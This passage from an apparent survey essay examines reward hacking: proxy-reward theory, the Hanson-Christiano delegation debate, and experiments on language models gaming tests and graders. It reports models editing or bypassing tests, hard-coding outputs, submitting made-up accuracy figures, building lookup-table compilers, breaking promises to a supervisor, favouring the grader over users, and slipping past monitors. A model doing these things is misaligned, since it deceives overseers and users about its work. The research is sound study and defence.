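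The general proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum: how often the policy takes each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other, and a policy that gives every action some probability can be changed in any direction. Over all stochastic policies, a pair is therefore unhackable only if both functions rank every policy identically or one of them scores all policies equally. The same result holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered.

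Skalse and colleagues found exceptions when the set of policies is finite, as when the robot must follow one of eight fixed cleaning plans. There is then always an unhackable pair of reward functions in which neither is constant and the two rank the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. The exception is of little practical help because it guarantees that a safe proxy exists but not that a designer's proxy is safe, and because a language model's word probabilities can vary almost continuously.

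The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to move from the better policy to the worse one. For example, a robot that fully maximises the proxy that leaves out the kitchen still cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, which is a decent result.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that fits this case better. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference robot cleans each room on half of all days, its true value is 1.5. The proxy's best policy has a true value of at least 2, so no hacking occurs. This looser definition makes safety provable in some cases. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions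 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards can't be hacked in this sense.

A correct reward isn't enough, either, if the agent plans with a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, with a few exceptions, such a model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order when the agent has a large enough range of policies. Here, even limiting the agent to a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee against this. If small errors are acceptable, there is a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan without risking a larger error. This bears on Ngo's suggestion that training on short tasks could prepare an AI system for long ones, because errors in the system's understanding of the world matter more over longer plans.

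### Where the true reward turns down

Whether training passes from a better policy to a worse one depends on the path it takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this path in the same space of frequencies. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The proxy and the true reward are directions in this space, with an angle between them. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, and then it has to move along that face.

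A two-dimensional version is like a walk on a map. The true goal is to get as far north as possible, but the walker follows a compass that points 60 degrees east of north. In the open, every ten steps take him 5 steps north. Then he reaches a wall that runs from northwest to southeast. He can still make a little progress in the compass direction by following the wall southeast, but every ten steps along it take him only about 2.6 steps in that direction and about 7 steps south.

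If his compass pointed 30 degrees east of north, he would turn northwest at the wall and continue to gain ground. At 45 degrees, a small difference in the compass sends him the opposite way. Each new wall bends his path further from the compass direction, so a reversal becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before it lowers the true reward. The designer first sets θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the open. If θ is 60 degrees, the walker stops when his gain falls below 0.87 of what it was in the open. He gains 1 per step in the open and 0.26 along the wall, so he stops at the wall.

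The rule is pessimistic. With the 30-degree compass and θ set to 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5, and the walker again stops at the wall because he would gain only 0.26 per step beyond it. This time, going on would have taken him further north, but the rule stops him because it would also have taken him away from some other goal within 30 degrees of the compass direction.

To find out how often the reversal occurs, the researchers trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and the falls were less severe for agents that cared mainly about immediate rewards. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world.

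The 19.3 percent figure comes from random rewards, so it doesn't measure how often the proxies in real products fail. Most of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so a developer who used the rule would often accept its drawbacks for protection that turned out to be unnecessary, and a developer racing competitors would be tempted to skip it. The rule also needs a sound estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as training with no rule at all. Experts can supply that estimate, but only where they can recognise good results.

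### Whether cleverer agents do more harm

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano had ignored what economists know about delegation. He pointed out that when principals can't see everything their agents know and do, the agents can earn *agency rents*, which are gains beyond the minimum it takes to hire them, and the principals get less of what they want. Hanson expected both effects to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI systems do twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation but still be better off overall.

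Christiano's argument, as Hanson reads it, needs the losses to outgrow the gains until people are catastrophically worse off. Hanson knew of nothing in a very large literature to support this. He noted that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational and still find modest rents. In his example, a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, needs help to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child does worse with a cleverer adviser. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

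His point about perfectly rational agents is weaker than it looks, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't be used to study what happens as agents become cleverer. The principal in these models is usually just as rational. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked for models with a less rational principal and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers.

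Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so she can refuse any contract that is worse for her than hiring nobody. In the teaching example, a school that understands its teacher drops a harmful bonus, so the losses are small partly because of what the school knows. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without realising that the agent can reach it in a disastrous way. They cite a case from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans succeeds by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Garrett said that the literature doesn't rule out such perverse incentives. Economists give them little attention because the bad result follows immediately from the assumption that the principal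 doesn't know what the agent can do.

Hanson was unconvinced, replying that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real failures. Simple models can also be useful. This is a fair defence of the literature on human agents, whose tricks employers have had a long time to learn, but it is less persuasive for agents whose options grow faster than anyone's experience of them.

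Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) that economists study delegation where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal, and that future institutions may be unable to punish AI systems in the same way. His examples include several child monarchs who lost power. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. These examples don't show that clever advisers are worse, since Armstrong picked only monarchs who fell. As a commenter noted, the useful comparison would be between how often advisers depose children and how often they depose adults.

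Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was a smaller problem because people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. This seems doubtful in a gradual scenario, where people might well put up with unenforceable agreements for years while the benefits exceeded the visible losses.

In a reply that Carlier and Davidson quote, Christiano said his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems earn ordinary rents and become collectively richer. Humans probably become richer too, but they lose relative influence, and he wrote that "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

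This answers Hanson's objection about size, but it doesn't fully fit the original scenario. The extortion, theft and police coercion in *What failure looks like* are absolute losses, and Carlier and Davidson accept that Hanson's reading was reasonable.

In the reply, much also depends on whether AI systems can keep what they earn. Hanson and Christiano agree that, by default, most of the wealth goes to the systems' owners. Software that its owner switches off after each job can't save anything. Cheap copying should increase competition among AI systems and lower rents, while complex and opaque tasks should raise them. Carlier and Davidson found no economic research on how these effects balance.

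It is also unclear whether AI systems belong in models built for people with interests of their own. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that economists take the agent's goals as given, whereas AI developers have to decide how to instil them. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), an AI system has no inherent conflict with its makers because it has only the values they program. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) disagrees, citing evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive. Unlike employers, developers can change what the agent wants, but they do so largely through training on measured results, which again relies on a proxy.

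Rents are probably the wrong thing to measure in the first half of Christiano's scenario, because a recommender system can sacrifice well-being for clicks without keeping anything for itself. The loss is closer to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the proxy omits attributes the principal cares about. Hanson had not seen a model of this kind, in which a principal delegates to an agent and the losses can grow without limit. They can do so because the principal sets one proxy and does not intervene afterward. Loss is no longer guaranteed if the principal can see the damage and switch the agent off.

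Hanson's optimism therefore holds as long as people can recognise what they are losing and still change the target. The historical record partly supports him. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher on AI risk, observed that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies and optimised them harder, while life has kept getting better. But for most of that time the optimisers were other people, whose methods were not far beyond what a regulator or rival could work out.

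## Experiments on how the gap grows with training and ability

To test whether training and ability widen the gap, researchers need a better measure to compare with the faulty one. Older experiments used a formula or another model for this, while tests of language models more often use hidden checks or a judge who reads what the model did.

### Training past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, examines how far developers can optimise a chatbot against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in place of human raters. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models,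 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. If R is the gold score and the original chatbot scores zero, the results fit two curves:

best of n answers: R = d × (α − β × d)

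reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how much the gold score gains from early optimisation, and β sets how much it loses as optimisation continues. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Reaching zero again, at d = 5, would take about 200 billion answers, because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its d values can't be compared with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves a chatbot much further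 from the original for the same change in score.

More optimisation against a fixed proxy first raised the gold score and then lowered it, but a more able chatbot did not exploit the proxy more. When the researchers replaced a chatbot of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the difference between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. The larger chatbot started out better and gained less from optimisation. The researchers compared only two sizes, but the result is a reason to treat the amount of optimisation and the ability of the system as separate factors.

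The gold model is the weak point because it is built like the proxies and may well share some of their errors. An answer that both models overrate counts as a real improvement. The gold model may also wrongly score the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. The curves show how far one model's scores diverge from another's, and the loss to a human reader could be larger or smaller.

Larger proxies did better in this setting, where everything else stayed the same. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight open reward models from different families on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a weakness. A 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most kinds of exploit than some 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so size alone is a poor guide to which reward model is safe to optimise.

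The same divergence appears in newer training methods. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with rewards based on rubric scores and compared those rewards with a cleaner one. In most settings, the rubric score kept rising after the clean reward had levelled off or begun to fall. The point at which this started varied widely, and in two settings it didn't happen, possibly because the model hadn't yet found the biases it could exploit. The affected models did worse at the kind of task they had trained on, but some barely declined on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks could miss the damage.

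### Sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied ability directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations (road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine faulty rewards for them. They mainly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

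In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell while the proxy reward rose or held steady. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the network switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one of these cases, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this. In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so correlation was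 as poor a safeguard here as in the statistical models.

How bad the result looks depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward includes a penalty for the political unpopularity of restricting people before they see signs of infection. Some voters would prefer the larger network's policy. In Riverraid, under a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally got better game scores as well. So not all faulty measures get worse as the optimiser gets better. Because the researchers wrote all nine measures themselves, the five that did get worse can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

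### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model can game a task it has never trained on, because it can read how the task will be scored. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model can do this. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can log someone else's sale. In another, a customer service agent can leave out the link to a rating form when the customer is angry. In a third, an email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message that recommends a better assistant. In a fourth, one of the files for a data-entry job is empty, and the model can invent an answer because the scoring script only checks the format.

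Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find out what training contributes, they compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the later model was the earlier one after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. It rose most on coding tasks, by an average of 301 percent, compared with 43 percent on the others. The pair with the smallest rise was also the least clean comparison, because its earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the rise also reflects skill, since a few of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into the data-entry job to game it.

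*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs, that could be completed honestly or by a shortcut. A record of every command shows which route the model took. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. Instead, it read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script never opens the model file, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty file. The two models' later training differs in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so Thaman treats the comparison only as strong evidence of an association.

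Training on the faulty measure doesn't fix the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid puzzles, some of which have a visible reward that differs from a hidden performance score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these puzzles into text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score stayed flat or fell. Their explanation is that the models were competent enough at the start to find some rewarding behaviour quickly, and settled on it before discovering the safe one. Telling the models to explore more didn't change this.

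Models below some level of ability show little gaming. In a coding environment with an exploitable reward, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a final gaming rate of 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 45 to 50 percent for three models with 7 to 8 billion.

Reasoning longer before answering affects gaming less than training does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models with an adjustable reasoning budget gamed more with a high budget than with a low one, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning meant less gaming. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, which suggests that some exploits don't depend on planning.

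### Following the grader

Christiano answered Ngo that a system trained to raise a score might keep trying to raise it. Ordinary tests can't show whether it does. As long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what users want, a model that aims to serve users behaves the same as one that aims for a high score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believes. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a version with the preferences swapped. If each copy then follows the preference its own documents attribute to the grader, it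 is acting on what it believes the grader prefers. The documents never describe how AI systems behave, so the model can't be copying behavior it read about in them.

The design requires a conflict between two parties, because if the documents said only that the grader likes double quotation marks in code, a helpful model might reasonably infer that users like them too.

The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They began with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run went on, the model sided more and more with the grader, whether the opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how often the model sided with each changed much less.

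The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finished tasks | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
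|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows that the late version kept its promises more often than the early version when it believed that honesty earned reward. An evaluator who tested both versions under those conditions would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

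To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but it failed on three of four tests for the user-pleasing version, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training. They also examined models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

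The trend in o3 might instead arise because later versions absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found that they didn't account for the change, although the rise was small and uneven on two of the four main coding tests. The results come from one training run and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Still, they are the most direct evidence so far for Christiano's side of the exchange, because they show a model's aim shifting towards the measurement as training continues.

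### Ability and the rate of gaming

The results above concern more training on the same kind of model. Results conflict on whether more capable models generally game specifications more often.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automated tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had cheated. On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent when one expected value was wrong and on 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other.

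*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write 30 whole programs, the largest of which was an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that used features in combination. The paper measures gaming as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) put 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agent could read and edit the tests. An AI judge flagged suspicious solutions, and people reviewed many of them.

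| Study | What counts as gaming | How abler or newer models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally more gaming, but less in newer Claude models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing more visible tests than hidden ones | Less gaming |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or tampering with tests | No significant trend over time, but less in newer Anthropic reasoning models |
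| Thaman | Taking any of six kinds of shortcut | Little overall relation to success on the tasks |

The definitions explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues count every difference between visible and hidden test results, and most of the differences they examined came from poor engineering. On the database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One program built this way passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the pieces couldn't work together. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. When they let agents see tests that combined features, the difference shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. This pattern suggests that the agents couldn't do the work, even with every incentive to. Such a measure will fall as models become better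 programmers, whether or not they become less willing to cheat.

Çağatan and Zhao's version of the boat race raises the same difficulty. Without any training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, like the boat in the lagoon, while a Qwen3 model that reasons at length completed laps. But the Qwen3 model also earned more of the visible reward, 24 points to 9, so GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like a mistake than successful gaming. The prompts also left out the goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had already acknowledged that such puzzles can seem unfair, since the agent is judged by a score it can't see.

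Even within one study, the rate of gaming can depend heavily on how gaming is defined. In EvilGenie, the AI judge found strict gaming in 4.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs. The figure rises to 25.3 percent if it includes heuristic solutions, which are programs that handle many cases without solving the problem in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, seems right to advise against pooling the different kinds of gaming into one rate and to draw no general conclusion about size from comparisons between models.

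Task difficulty matters at least as much. In nine of EvilGenie's problems, the tests reject some correct answers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded the expected outputs in four of these nine, but in only 0.7 percent of the other 145. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs but only 2.9 percent of the short programming puzzles with one wrong value in the tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports cheating rates from 16.3 to 82.5 percent, depending on the type of task.

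Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making the honest solution harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23, and all 13 models gamed more. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never taken a shortcut on the standard tasks, took one in 1.8 percent of runs. An increase that small could be chance in one model, but increases in all 13 are hard to explain that way.

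A falling rate of gaming on a fixed benchmark is hard to interpret, because improving models can solve more of the same problems without cheating. Gabor and colleagues accept that gaming may only have moved to harder tasks, which people will give to better models.

The relation between ability and gaming also depends on the developer. Across Thaman's 13 models, the correlation between success on the tasks and the rate of gaming is only about 0.26. Among the five OpenAI models, though, it is about 0.9. GPT-4o has the lowest success rate and games least, while o3 has the highest and games most. Among the four Anthropic models, the two most successful never gamed the standard tasks. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they show how a weak overall correlation can hide opposite patterns among developers. Which developer's models are the exception also varies between studies.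 Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which more capable models gamed more except for GPT models, whereas in ImpossibleBench the exception was Claude.

A model's ranking can change sharply from one evaluation to another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was one of the two models that gamed least across Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings, but it gamed the most by far on EvilGenie's well-posed problems. The wording of the instructions can also matter more than the model or its developer. On ImpossibleBench's puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose instruction and 1 percent of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests.

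It is also unclear how far cheating rates in staged tests carry over to ordinary use. ImpossibleBench leaves a model no honest way to pass, which makes cheating easy to identify but the conditions unusual. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews experiments on reward hacking and finds that models are clearly capable of it, and that the main uncertainty is when they would do it under natural conditions.

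### How elaborate the gaming becomes

A model that games less often may still do it in ways that are harder to catch. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated on ImpossibleBench's contradictory software tasks by editing the tests, which is easy to spot and block. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They sometimes returned an object that equals anything it is compared with, or wrote a function that counts how often it has run and changes its answer accordingly. Making the test files read-only stops the editing but not these other methods. AI monitors that read the solutions caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software tasks.

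Ability doesn't fully explain these differences. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most capable models in the test but still relied mainly on the crude method. Some exploits do require skill, however. In SpecBench, Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and submitted a "compiler" that looks up the answers. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around Codex chose the lookup table over the real compiler because it keeps whichever program scores best on the visible tests.

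More search didn't reliably bring agents back to honest solutions. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero throughout, and in several setups the largest gaps grew as the search went on.

Claim 2, that more capable systems widen the gap, therefore holds only in a restricted form. Training harder on a faulty measure often widens the gap, sometimes suddenly, and reinforcement learning tends to make language models more likely to exploit measures they haven't seen before. The broader idea that more capable models game more often lacks comparable support. Anthropic, for example, appears to have released a better model that games less on some set of tasks. Experiments on repair would be needed to determine how much of that reduction comes from attempts to stop gaming during training.

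Few of these studies measure how much damage each case does, which is the evidence the claim needs most. SpecBench comes closest. For programs that take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest difference between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. For programs that take more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th percentile of the difference rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in length, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. On tasks of the same length, better models had smaller differences. But developers use better models for longer tasks, where people can check less of the work, and the added length counteracts the improvement from ability.

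## Experiments on repairing the measure

AI developers go through the cycle of correction whenever they catch a model gaming its tests during training. Researchers can test claim 3, that correction falls behind, on a small scale by training the same model with and without a repair and comparing the two.

### Hiding the answers

Many coding agents learn by repairing real software. Developers take a public project from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and restore the version from just before someone fixed a bug. They reward the agent if its fix passes the project's tests. But the original fix already exists, so an agent that can find it doesn't have to write one.

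The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes this problem. A copy of a project can include its later history, which contains the fix, so the team removed the parts of the copy that led to that history. Later in training, the model began to reconnect the project to GitHub or download a fresh copy. Agents need internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team kept it on but blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for downloading, and told the model that the action was prohibited. Without this blocker, the model found new ways to retrieve the answer as it became more capable. After reading records of the model's work with the blocker in place, the team concluded that the gaming had effectively disappeared.

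*Maco-RL* (2026) needed a similar clean-up. Its models copied fixes from the project history and recovered missing functions from spare copies of the code. The developers deleted the history and the spare copies, and protected the test files so that a model's changes to them couldn't affect its score.

Manual inspection finds only the gaming that people recognise. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reviewed Qwen-Turbo's attempts in environments where the team had already closed the known leaks. The model still searched the project history in 21 percent of its attempts, and these attempts passed slightly less often than average. In 4 percent it retrieved some version of the finished solution, and 72 percent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

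The team takes the below-average results as a sign that its clean-up had made the known shortcuts less rewarding. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't control for problem difficulty. If the model mostly looks for shortcuts on problems it can't solve, attempts that use a shortcut could have a low pass rate even if the shortcut helps a lot.

### Watching how the model works

The tests check only the finished code, so the Qwen Team added a monitor that checks how the model produced it. The monitor compares the model's commands, downloads and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, and a match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts and adds any new shortcuts that recur to the list.

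The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row of the table is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Average result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The repaired model solved 50% more problems without a flagged shortcut, but its total pass rate was almost 8 points lower. A developer who looked only at the total would have thought the repair had made the model worse. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean solutions fell sharply.

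The 0.6 percent is a minimum, because the same monitor trained the model and decided which solutions were clean, so any shortcut missing from its list was counted as clean. The regular reviews reduce this problem, but they also depend on an AI system recognising shortcuts. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. In the earlier example of one exploit in a thousand, repairs kept up only if exploits became rarer at least as fast as the search grew. Repairing after every stretch of training is a practical way to try to meet that condition.

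A single repair is sometimes enough, at least for a while. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, agents learned to put increasingly complex code in their responses, which led an AI judge to approve incorrect answers. The researchers added a check on the style of the responses, and the exploit didn't return in their follow-up experiments.

The Qwen Team had a similar problem with web design. Judges that looked at a page's code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. The team replaced them with a judge that opens the page in a browser and tries the buttons and forms. The model then got better test scores, and the length of its code stayed stable. This repair looks more robust than the style check, which blocks one trick, because the browser test measures something closer to what a user wants, which is a page that works.

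### Gaming that comes back

A decline in gaming doesn't always mean the problem has gone away. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming puzzles and deliberately let them rewrite the tests.

In the first ten or so training steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own solutions failed the new tests too. They then went back to trying to solve the puzzles. After about step 25, they started rewriting the tests again, this time so that any program would pass, and gaming dominated the rest of the run. Both models showed this pattern in all five repetitions. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen gaming decline without any repair, and might well have stopped worrying about it.

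Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to gaming because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When they switched to easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to gaming. They also limited how many correct solutions the models could learn from at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner the gaming came back. These results agree with Thaman's finding that models take more shortcuts when the honest route gets longer, and they suggest that making a task easier can sometimes work as a repair.

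Their own repair uses the model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences about tasks other than coding. In each pair, one sentence described a shortcut, such as closing a customer's support ticket without fixing the problem, and the other described doing the task properly. They used the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence as a pattern associated with shortcuts. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts that showed this pattern strongly.

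| Training | Gaming by Phi-4-mini | Gaming by Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Penalty based on internal activity | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The repair also restored much of the models' ability to do the task. Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2 percent of the test puzzles after unchecked gaming, 12 percent after the repair and 15.2 percent when it had never had access to the tests. But even after the repair, it still gamed a quarter of the time when it could. The AI judge, which had only general instructions to look for exploits, did almost as well as the more elaborate method. Both models are far smaller than those in commercial use. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that a real developer could simply stop a model from editing the tests.

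Using a more capable model can change the kind of gaming instead of ending it. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. The developers switched to a larger model, but in some cases it sped up the easy operations and left the slow, important ones untouched. They then gave no reward to any answer that used the library's ready-made functions.

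Strict checks can withstand gaming even on long tasks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take an agent hours, agents tried to game 15 of the 20 audited tasks. Gaming would have saved effort, since these attempts used only 5 to 45 percent as much text as honest work on the same task, but none of them earned a reward. This is encouraging, although a benchmark gives an agent far fewer chances to learn from its failures than training does.

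### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often shows when a model is about to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor the reasoning of a model doing coding tasks. This monitor detected 95 percent of the instances of the two most common exploits, compared with 60 percent for a monitor given only the model's actions.

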